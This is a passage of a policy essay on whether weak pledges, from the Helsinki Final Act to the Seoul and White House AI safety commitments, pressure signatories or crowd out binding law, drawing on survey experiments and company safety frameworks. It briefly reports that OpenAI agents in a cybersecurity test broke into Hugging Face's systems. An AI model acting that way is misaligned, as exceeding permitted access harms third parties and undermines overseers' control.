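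Some Soviet leaders were uneasy about these passages. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured them that they would remain masters in their own house. Many in the West agreed with him. Ronald Reagan, who was about to run for president, opposed the agreement, and other critics said that President Ford had accepted Soviet control of eastern Europe in exchange for words.

The signatories had also agreed to publish the text, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected reports of violations and sent them to the governments that had signed. Similar groups started in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977 more than 240 Czechoslovaks, including the playwright Václav Havel, published Charter 77, which listed the rights their government had formally accepted but was denying.

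These groups had a forum, because the Final Act provided for further meetings to review what the signatories had done. Diplomats met in Belgrade from 1977, in Madrid from 1980 and in Vienna from 1986. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, and western delegates brought up the cases of individual prisoners. Communist governments often called this interference in their internal affairs. That objection became less convincing with each meeting they attended, since they had agreed to discuss how the signatories were carrying out the text.

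For years the activists were worse off for having taken the text seriously. The police arrested Orlov in 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. By September 1982 only three active members of the Moscow group were still free in the Soviet Union, and they dissolved it. Anyone assessing the human-rights passages then would have judged them a failure.

The Soviet government began releasing large numbers of political prisoners in 1987. In January 1989, at the end of the Vienna meeting, it accepted a procedure that let any signatory raise an individual case and request a reply. By the end of that year, more than fourteen years after the signing, communist rule had collapsed across most of eastern Europe and Havel was president of Czechoslovakia.

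Many other factors helped cause that outcome. The Soviet economy had stagnated, the price of its oil exports collapsed in 1986, and the arms race and the war in Afghanistan were expensive. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, had his own reasons for reform and decided not to send troops to save allied governments. Poland's opposition drew its strength from striking workers and the Catholic Church. Albania refused to take part in the Helsinki conference, yet its communists also lost power, though later than their neighbours. Romania signed the Final Act but had hardly any organised Helsinki movement, and its government fell in a violent uprising.

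The Final Act gave small, isolated groups a common language and a lawful-sounding reason to write to foreign governments, and it gave those governments a reason to raise the groups' cases. Moscow also wanted things from Western states, such as trade and arms agreements, which a bad reputation could put at risk. Even so, the Final Act probably did not bring down communism.

Researchers study Helsinki because it had results, and wider surveys of human-rights treaties are less encouraging. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argued in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) that governments often ratify such treaties as window dressing, and that their conduct at times gets worse afterwards. Repressive states join at about the same rate as states with good records. In *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer attributed this to the respectability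 they could gain easily by signing. But the 2005 study also found that pressure from civil society improved governments' conduct. Beth Simmons developed that point in a 2009 book, arguing that treaties help where citizens have both a reason to demand their rights and the means to organise or go to court. She found the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies, where people had less to gain, nor stable dictatorships, where they could do little. On both accounts, signing a treaty changes little unless people inside the country use it to press their government.

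### What a pledge does to public opinion

Experiments, unlike historical cases, can show what people would have thought if their government had never made a promise, at least when the promise is imaginary. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2020) tested pledges under the Paris climate agreement, in which each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

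In late 2018 the researchers asked 2,230 American adults to imagine the year 2021. Some read that the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25% within ten years. Others read that it had refused to join or make a pledge. Everyone then chose between pairs of policies. A 25% cut would raise a typical household's energy bill by $32 a month, a 10% cut would raise it by $10, and doing nothing would not raise it. In a later experiment, 1,248 people read about a pledge of either 10% or 30%.

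| Share who preferred | No pledge | Pledge of 10% | Pledge of 25% | Pledge of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 25% cut to doing nothing | 64% | 76% | 78% | 69% |
| A 25% cut to a 10% cut | 36% | 28% | 65% | 57% |
| A 10% cut to doing nothing | 74% | 84% | 75% | 71% |

The 25% pledge raised support for the 25% cut by 14 percentage points when the alternative was to do nothing, and by 29 points when the alternative was a 10% cut. In the second comparison, support went from a clear minority to a clear majority. The effect extended beyond people who already wanted strict climate policy. When the alternative was inaction, support rose by 19 points among Republicans and 10 among Democrats. An extra sentence telling half the participants that the agreement had no penalties made no difference to their answers.

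The pledge produced a majority for the 25% cut only when the cut cost less. Another experiment, with 1,574 people, varied the monthly cost of the 25% cut. At $64 a month, the pledge raised the share who preferred it to the 10% cut from 27% to 63%. At $128 a month, it raised that share from 19% to 45%.

The most important result for advocates of weak texts is that the 10% pledge made people more willing to do something but lowered support for the deeper cut from 36% to 28%. People seem to have used the promised level as their standard, which the 10% cut already met. If public pressure works this way, it can force a government to keep a modest promise while support for anything stricter falls.

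These effects may be larger than those a real pledge would produce. Participants who read about a pledge were told which policies would honour it and which would violate it, whereas a real government can dispute such claims. The study compared joining with publicly refusing to join, so part of the difference may come from the refusal. The researchers also analysed only the answers of people who had passed a comprehension check on the scenario.

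In separate experiments, the same researchers, Tingley and Tomz, tested the step in which critics quote the promise. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, 2,884 Americans read that their country had pledged a 25% cut and then delivered 25%, 5% or nothing. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

| What the United States did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with it |
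|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism lowered approval mainly when the government had done a little to keep its promise. It made almost no difference when the government had done nothing, since few people approved of that anyway, or when it had kept its promise. A government that had done a little would gain only nine points of approval by keeping its promise in full if there were no criticism, but about thirty if every failure were criticized. Criticism therefore made it much harder to get credit for a token effort, which is a common response to a weak text.

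Governments can respond to criticism, however. When 1,160 people read that the United States had apologised and promised to do more, the damage from criticism of the 5% cut shrank from 22 points to 8. A defiant reply, tested on 1,214 people, reduced it only to 16. A government gives up little by apologising if it can repeat the apology every year, and Tingley and Tomz did not test how long the public would keep accepting one.

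In an experiment with 2,878 people in January 2021, criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval by 13 to 19 points, with no systematic difference between criticism from American allies and from other countries. Respondents' party mattered more. In the first shaming experiment, criticism of that cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

The researchers in these studies showed participants the criticism. Outside a survey, someone has to publicise it, and one of the researchers in UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* thought that campaigning organisations and the news media were better at this. No comparable experiment on AI pledges has settled whether people would react the same way to a broken promise about testing models, which affects them less visibly than an energy bill.

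### What a text needs in order to entrap

A simple comparison shows what these cases have in common. Let *c* be what it would cost a government to act as it promised, *p* the probability that the people it cares about will judge its inaction a breach, and *L* what it loses if they do. Leaving other benefits aside, the government acts when

*c* < *p* × *L*.

If a signatory loses 10 units by acting and 40 from a recognised breach, the potential loss outweighs the burden of acting only when the probability of recognition exceeds one in four. Critics can try to raise that probability (*p*) and the loss from a recognised breach (*L*), but drafters largely decide how far critics can succeed.

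The first condition is that outsiders can recognise a breach, because otherwise *p* is close to zero. Exact wording helps but is not always necessary. The human-rights passages of the Final Act were broad, but when the police arrested people for reporting on compliance with them, the contradiction was obvious even without legal expertise. The promise of a united Europe was vaguer still, but the applicants turned it into the yes-or-no question of whether they could join.

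A weak promise also needs an audience that cares and keeps asking about it, such as voters, other governments or a few dozen dissidents with foreign contacts. Regular review meetings help because they give that audience a date on which the government has to answer.

*L* will be small unless the signatory values its reputation with that audience. France wanted good relations with the new democracies, and Moscow wanted western trade. But a government whose supporters cheer when it defies foreign critics may gain from a public quarrel. A promise is also easier to disown after a change of government. The Soviet Communist Party that had signed at Helsinki was still in power when critics quoted the text, whereas a newly elected president can call the promise his predecessor's mistake.

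Finally, entrapment takes time. The Helsinki process took more than a decade, and the central European states waited fifteen years after 1989 for EU membership. A later section discusses whether AI development leaves that much time.

All four conditions are hard to meet at once, because the easier a breach is to recognise, the less likely an insincere government is to sign. Entrapment therefore works best on signatories that misjudge the consequences of signing. Gromyko underestimated what dissidents would do with the Final Act. The founders of the European Community could not know that Soviet control would end and that the Poles would accept their invitation. Similarly, a serious AI accident might make a sentence that was harmless in 2023 very awkward for the governments that signed it.

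### One Bletchley sentence and one red line

At Bletchley, governments resolved to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of AI. Under a hypothetical red line, by contrast, governments would promise to block the release of any model that, in a test by a national safety institute, copies itself to another computer without human permission.

| Condition | Bletchley sentence | Red line on self-copying |
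|---|---|---|
| Recognisable breach | Almost none, since each government decides what is appropriate | Yes, if the institute has to publish its results |
| Audience that cares | Specialists and campaigners, with no regular review of what each signatory has done | The same people, plus rival companies and reporters who can follow a failed test |
| Signatory that values its reputation | Varies, and several governments have changed since 2023 | Varies in the same way |
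| Time | No deadline for action | A dispute would come to a head at each release |

The red line does better on three of the four conditions, but a government could still excuse a breach by saying that the testers had used unrealistic settings or that national security required the release. Precise wording is also not enough to expose a secret breach. For example, critics would need access to a state's command system to know whether it had broken a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Neither text would make a government care what its critics think.

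There seems to be no documented case of a government changing a decision because someone quoted the Bletchley Declaration to it. The closest thing to a test came in February 2025, when critics complained that the Paris statement had abandoned the concerns of Bletchley. France, the host, had signed the earlier declaration but did not restore its warning. The French did not have to defend a breach, because nobody at Bletchley had promised to repeat the warning.

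The lack of results from Bletchley so far does not prove that entrapment has failed, since three years after Helsinki, Orlov had only just been sentenced. But by then the Final Act had produced monitoring groups in five Soviet republics, a commission of the US Congress and a review conference at which delegates accused one another of breaking their word. The Bletchley Declaration has produced nothing similar. Governments could have used the later summits to review what each of them had done about the declaration, but they negotiated new texts instead.

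## What became of the companies' voluntary safety promises

AI companies offer a better test of entrapment than governments do, because they promised to complete a specific task by a set date. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out how a developer will check its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them.

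The sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu also signed, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, which brought the total to twenty.

Each company that signed promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and tell the public how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risks below its thresholds. Governments did not sign anything as demanding at any of the four summits.

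That clause is weaker than it looks because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them. The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publish their reasons. A company can therefore raise an inconvenient threshold, explain why, and still claim to have kept its word.

### Who met the deadline

Nobody in Seoul gave an outside body the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises. The most convenient count is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page where METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, lists what the signatories have published. One version dates from soon after the Paris deadline and another from about the end of 2025.

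| Signatories that had | Soon after the deadline | About December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 11 | 12 |
| Published something narrower (IBM, Samsung) | 2 | 2 |
| Published neither | 7 | 6 |

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework by the first count, and no others had by the second. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

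The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish their safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all did so in the first ten days of February 2025, although xAI's was still a draft. It is hard to explain that timing without the deadline.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Google published its first a few days before the Seoul summit. When these three signed, they promised to do what they had already done, which is another instance of the selection effect. The Seoul promise can therefore have produced at most nine of the twelve frameworks, none of them from the three developers that had gone furthest in planning for severe risks.

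Once the deadline had passed, the companies that had missed it felt little pressure to catch up, and in about ten months only Nvidia did. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has signed the red-lines campaign's demand for robust enforcement, but at the end of 2025 it still had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics saw this as a breach of promises the company had made in Seoul and to the US government.

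Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, replied that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when it fully launched the model. But days earlier, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published a short model card, the document in which it usually reports on such tests, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them, according to TIME.

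In July a member of Parliament asked the British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, whether Google had kept its promise. The minister who answered welcomed Google's latest safety framework and said she expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements", but she did not say whether Google had done so (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter organised by PauseAI. The letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now has 63 signatories. The parliamentarians mainly cited the company's promise to explain how outsiders take part in risk assessments. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say for each model which outsiders had tested it and when.

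Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). After previously failing to tell reporters, the company also told TIME that its outside testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the British government's AI Security Institute. But Google had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

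Four leading developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Google could defend itself on the wording of the Seoul commitments. The signatories had promised to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. They had also promised to explain the role of outsiders, but they had not set a deadline or promised to name those outsiders. They had not defined "deploy", so Google could call a model in public use an experiment. The parliamentarians were right that a reader of the promise would have expected better, but they could not point to a deadline Google had missed. In terms of the conditions for entrapment, Google had a reply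 that its audience could not easily rule out, and the government best placed to reject it chose not to.

The campaign did obtain the names of the testers, and Google's later conduct came closer to what the letter had asked for. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates from November 2025, the month the company released the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complained that the report still did not name the outside testers. In December, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing models including Gemini 3, and announced wider cooperation with the institute.

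Neither document refers to the letter, and Google had other reasons to report sooner. By then it had signed a European code that requires developers to report on their models, and California had passed a law that would soon require a public report with each release.

Google's rivals had similar lapses. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had still not published a safety report when the letter appeared. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that writes long research summaries, 22 days after release. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not a frontier model. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, said his group had picked Google because DeepMind's London headquarters were nearby. He concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and asked for regulation.

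### From promise to law

California adopted such regulation within weeks, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. A company that trains frontier models and earns more than $500 million a year must now publish a safety framework and follow it. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

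The law settles much of what Google and the parliamentarians had argued about. The report is due no later than the release, and a company deploys a model when it makes it available for others to use. An exception covers models shared mainly so that others can develop or evaluate them. A company might try to stretch this exception to cover an "experimental" release, but it would have trouble doing so for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

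| Promise made in Seoul | Duty of large developers in California |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes |
| Explain the role of outsiders in assessing risks | Yes, in a report due by the time of release |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Must describe its thresholds, but chooses them itself |
| Do not develop or deploy a model that stays above them | Only if the company's own framework says so, and the company may change the framework if it publishes its reasons |

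The promises to disclose became law, but not the promise to stop. The same thing happened in New York, where the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would drop the ban and bring the text closer to California's. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also makes the voluntary practice mandatory.

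The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly those that could cause harm on a large scale. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it must write a safety framework and send it to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Mistral signed the code without having published the framework it promised in Seoul, while Meta refused to sign although it had published its own.

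Judging by the dates, lawmakers would probably have done something without the Seoul promises, though not necessarily all of this. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit. His bill would have required developers to write safety protocols and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it that September, and Wiener then wrote SB 53.

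The companies' existing practices probably influenced the second bill's contents. In its opening findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. A company that had published a framework could hardly argue that publishing one was impossible or ruinous. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it. This resembles entrapment, although lawmakers relied more on the companies' actions than on their statements.

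The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for the practice, which Anthropic began in 2023. The summit's deadline for signatories pushed Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others to join in, which made it easier to describe the practice as normal for the industry. The next section considers whether lawmakers settled for disclosure because the companies already offered it, and would otherwise have demanded more.

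### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the first company to publish a safety framework, later removed the most demanding part of it. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards did not keep up. The third version, in effect since 24 February 2026, omits that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

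Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. Governments face the same problem in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. But competition was already fierce when Anthropic made the pledge. If the company was going to drop the pledge once rivals came close, the pledge was always conditional, and the earlier versions gave readers reason to think it was firmer.

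In Seoul, Anthropic had also signed a clause against developing a model whose risks it could not reduce. Critics could quote that clause against the new policy, but the company could point to the sentence that lets approaches evolve. That sentence requires only that a company publish the change and its reasons, and Anthropic had published both. SB 53 similarly lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and justifies the change.

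Anthropic replaced the pledge with more disclosure, promising regular reports on the risks of its models. In May 2026 METR (2026), an outside group, reviewed the first report's section on AI's contribution to AI research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Among other faults, the company had relied on a survey of model use whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. The main consequence for Anthropic is embarrassment, whereas under the old policy such a finding might have fed into a decision about whether to pause.

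In the same month as Anthropic's change, companies at the New Delhi summit made new promises that had little to do with severe risk. They agreed to share anonymised findings on how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs and the economy, and to test models better in more languages and cultural settings. Both promises are useful, but neither would delay a dangerous model. The companies did not withdraw their Seoul promises, but they did not use the summit to report on them either, so the signatories without a framework did not have to explain why they lacked one.

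### An accord for six and a pledge by two

In September 2026 the American companies made two further sets of promises within 17 days, both with few signatories. The pressure to make them came largely from an incident in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The first promise came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei pledged in an essay that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with about the same access as its staff. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

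The second was the White House Accord of 29 September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described Trump as encouraging companies to find "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which leaves open how much the auditor or evaluator would be allowed to see.

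Anthropic carried out much of its pledge within five weeks. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A source told Reuters that Anthropic then became more open in the talks.

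Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory they do other significant business with.

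OpenAI took until 16 November to announce its agreements, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how AI models behave, and the terms differ for each.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time and people | Six people | Six people from Apollo for four months; a team from Transluce for six weeks |
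| What they can see | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records, depending on the assessment |
| Whom they can talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
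| What they can publish | Findings without a company veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can publish two reports and explain how redactions affect them, but needs OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence to use what staff say |

METR's role at OpenAI is much narrower than its role at Anthropic. In its first OpenAI assessment, it will look for misbehaviour in a single large training run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

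Critics recognised within a day that practice fell short of the pledge, because Altman had promised "employee-like access" and most people know roughly what an employee can do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, observed that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine an employee who could discuss company business only with approved colleagues, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

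Even the limited access goes well beyond what outsiders had before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and another researcher had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they did not trust. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, so readers of its reports should be able to tell what it could not examine.

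The accord itself is harder to credit with any effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented its assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. But both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised more than this before the accord existed. Any effect would therefore have to appear at Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and there seems to be no public sign yet of evaluators working inside those four companies on comparable terms.

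The two pledges don't clearly support the case for small groups either. Both companies were trying to recover from embarrassing incidents, and California sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement over what the attorney general called a "loss of control". That pressure might have led them to admit outsiders even if they hadn't promised to. The promise mattered more for the terms of access than for whether outsiders got in, because it gave people a standard to bargain from.

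One of those people was Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He saw outside assessors haggling with the company over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made a public commitment. He recalled that nobody had a good answer. OpenAI dismissed him and two others in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Balesni and one of the others believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes.

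OpenAI and Transluce say they plan a second assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

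## Whether weak texts crowd out stronger rules

California and New York wrote the companies' promises to disclose into law but left out the promise to stop. Perhaps neither governor would have signed a stronger law. But the voluntary frameworks may also have weakened support for one by making disclosure look sufficient.

Displacement, like depth, can only be judged against something nobody can observe, which here is the support a stronger rule would have had without the weak text. If the stronger rule had no chance of being adopted anyway, the weak text did not displace it. And if a voluntary programme does deal with half of a problem, people may be right to want less regulation afterwards.

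A weak text can reduce support for stronger rules in several ways. Voters may hear that governments or companies have acted and turn to other worries. Officials who would rather not legislate can cite the text as a reason to wait. Campaigners who spend a year on a declaration have less time for a bill, and after praising the declaration in public they may find it awkward to call it inadequate. Researchers have tested the effect on voters fairly often, the effect on officials much less, and the division of campaigners' time hardly at all.

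### A carbon tax and a cheaper alternative

In 2019 three researchers published six experiments on whether a mild policy lowers support for a demanding one. In most of them the demanding policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon, and the mild one required electricity suppliers to put households on a green plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the early experiments, some could only adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt either policy, both or neither. The later experiments mainly varied which policy people decided on first. In a version about pensions, the demanding policy was an expansion of social security and the mild one enrolled workers in a savings plan by default.

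| Participants and policies | Support for the demanding policy, alone or first | Support with the mild policy available or first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people, climate | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people, climate | 72% | 63% |
| Same experiment, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 802 people, climate, costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| Same experiment, carbon tax with the pension default | 44% | 44% |
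| 1,208 people, climate | 61% | 43% |
| Same experiment, pensions | 59% | 41% |
| 641 public-policy graduates, climate | 76% | 59% |
| Same experiment, pensions | 64% | 54% |
| 757 people, climate | 70% | 60% |

Four of the nine falls could each be due to chance, but when the researchers pooled the climate results, they found a clear effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. It appeared only when both policies addressed the same problem, so a general reluctance to adopt two policies at once does not explain it. Support for the carbon tax fell about as much among the policy graduates as among other people, even though more than half of the graduates had held jobs that involved public policy.

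Participants usually rated the green default as at least as effective as the tax, although it would cut emissions far less. The researchers thought people were glad to believe in a cheap solution. In the last experiment, they tried to correct this by explaining to some participants that the default would have little effect on total emissions. Support for the tax was 72% in this group, against 60% among people who heard about the default without that explanation. Pointing out that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes raised support to 73%. Neither explanation noticeably reduced support for the default.

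The order of the two decisions also mattered, but only in one direction. People who decided on the tax first were just as willing to adopt the default afterwards. This suggests that campaigners who want both a weak text and a strong law should ask for the law first.

The survey took five minutes and asked about hypothetical decisions, and the comparison with AI is loose. A carbon tax raises the respondent's own bills, whereas rules for a handful of AI developers would have no visible cost for most voters. Voters therefore have less reason to favor a weaker substitute than the developers and the governments that want their investment.

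### When companies act first

The Seoul promises came from the companies that a law would regulate, unlike a default electricity plan. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested that situation in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on environmental rules with voters, activists and government officials. When told about relatively modest voluntary programmes in which companies restrained their own behaviour, all three groups were less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

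The breadth strategy aims for full participation, but achieving it may make a law seem less necessary. A text signed by all twenty companies in an industry may look like a solution, whereas one signed by only twelve leaves an obvious gap for a law to fill. Seeing less need for a law could be partly reasonable, because a programme that covers a whole industry does more good than one that covers half of it.

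The result for voters has not held up well. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, reported two experiments with over 2,800 Americans, based on real company promises and legislative proposals. In one, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste improved people's opinion of the company's morals and credibility but had no significant effect on their support for a law requiring deposits on bottles. The pledges also did not make the company noticeably more persuasive when it argued for or against the law.

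For the other experiment, Kim and colleagues looked for conditions in which opinion would shift easily. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce neonicotinoid use, along with an endorsement from Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about three points out of 100.

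The small total effect combined two opposite reactions. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to fight a law, and this belief was associated with more support for a law. These readers also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the original comparison, in which the whole industry acts, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points.

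A study with money at stake reached a similar conclusion. In *Green Investing and Political Behavior*, Kölbel, Ramelli and colleagues (2026) offered people a climate-friendly investment fund shortly before Switzerland's referendum on a climate law. Kölbel and colleagues' 2023 working paper reports a representative Swiss sample of 2,051 participants. Participants could then donate part of their payout to the campaign for or against the law (University of St. Gallen, *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy*). The offer did not reduce donations to the law's supporters or people's intention to vote for it, and a British replication gave similar results. If anything, support rose a little.

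Some later findings differ. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports the effect described in its title. In Tingley and Tomz's survey on the Paris climate agreement, a modest pledge lowered support for a deeper emissions cut. Of these experiments, this may be the closest to a weak AI declaration, because a government made the pledge and people could mistake its low standard for the right one.

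Together, the experiments do not support the claim that voluntary promises generally make the public lose interest in law. Interest fell most when people had to choose directly between a painful policy and a painless one, or when the promise gave a figure for how much was enough. Most AI declarations contain no such figure and reach few voters.

### Public opinion on AI rules

Surveys about AI offer only indirect evidence on whether weak texts crowd out stronger rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between packages of rules. On average they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. These preferences held whatever the AI was used for. To displace government rules, a voluntary promise by companies would have to overcome a fairly settled public preference for government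 authority.

Company promises might weaken public support for regulation by making people trust the industry more. In most of the statistical models in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted the industry more were less supportive of both mild and strict regulation, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Both results are correlational, and neither survey examined whether the same people changed their opinions after a company made a promise.

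### Officials who cited voluntary texts

Officials, rather than voters, usually decide whether a bill on frontier AI goes ahead. Several have cited voluntary arrangements when explaining why they did not want binding rules, or did not want them yet.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties in the EU's AI Act for the general-purpose models on which other products are built. In a joint paper, they proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions. The codes could be based on principles that the G7 group of rich democracies had agreed a few weeks earlier in its Hiroshima process. The three governments were using a weak international text to argue against a stronger regional law, but EU negotiators agreed on binding duties for these models the following month.

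In February 2024 the British government said it would consider binding duties only if, among other conditions, it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. It set no date for deciding and did not define how much non-compliance would be too much. By April most of the developers that had promised early access to their models had not given it to Britain's AI Safety Institute, but the government did not introduce a bill before it lost power in July.

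When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 that September, he mentioned in his message that the federal AI Safety Institute, which had no power to compel anyone, was developing guidance on national security risks, but this was a minor part of his case. According to *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, an autumn 2024 analysis by the Washington think tank Brookings, he objected that a bill applying only to foundational models did not adequately address the risks.

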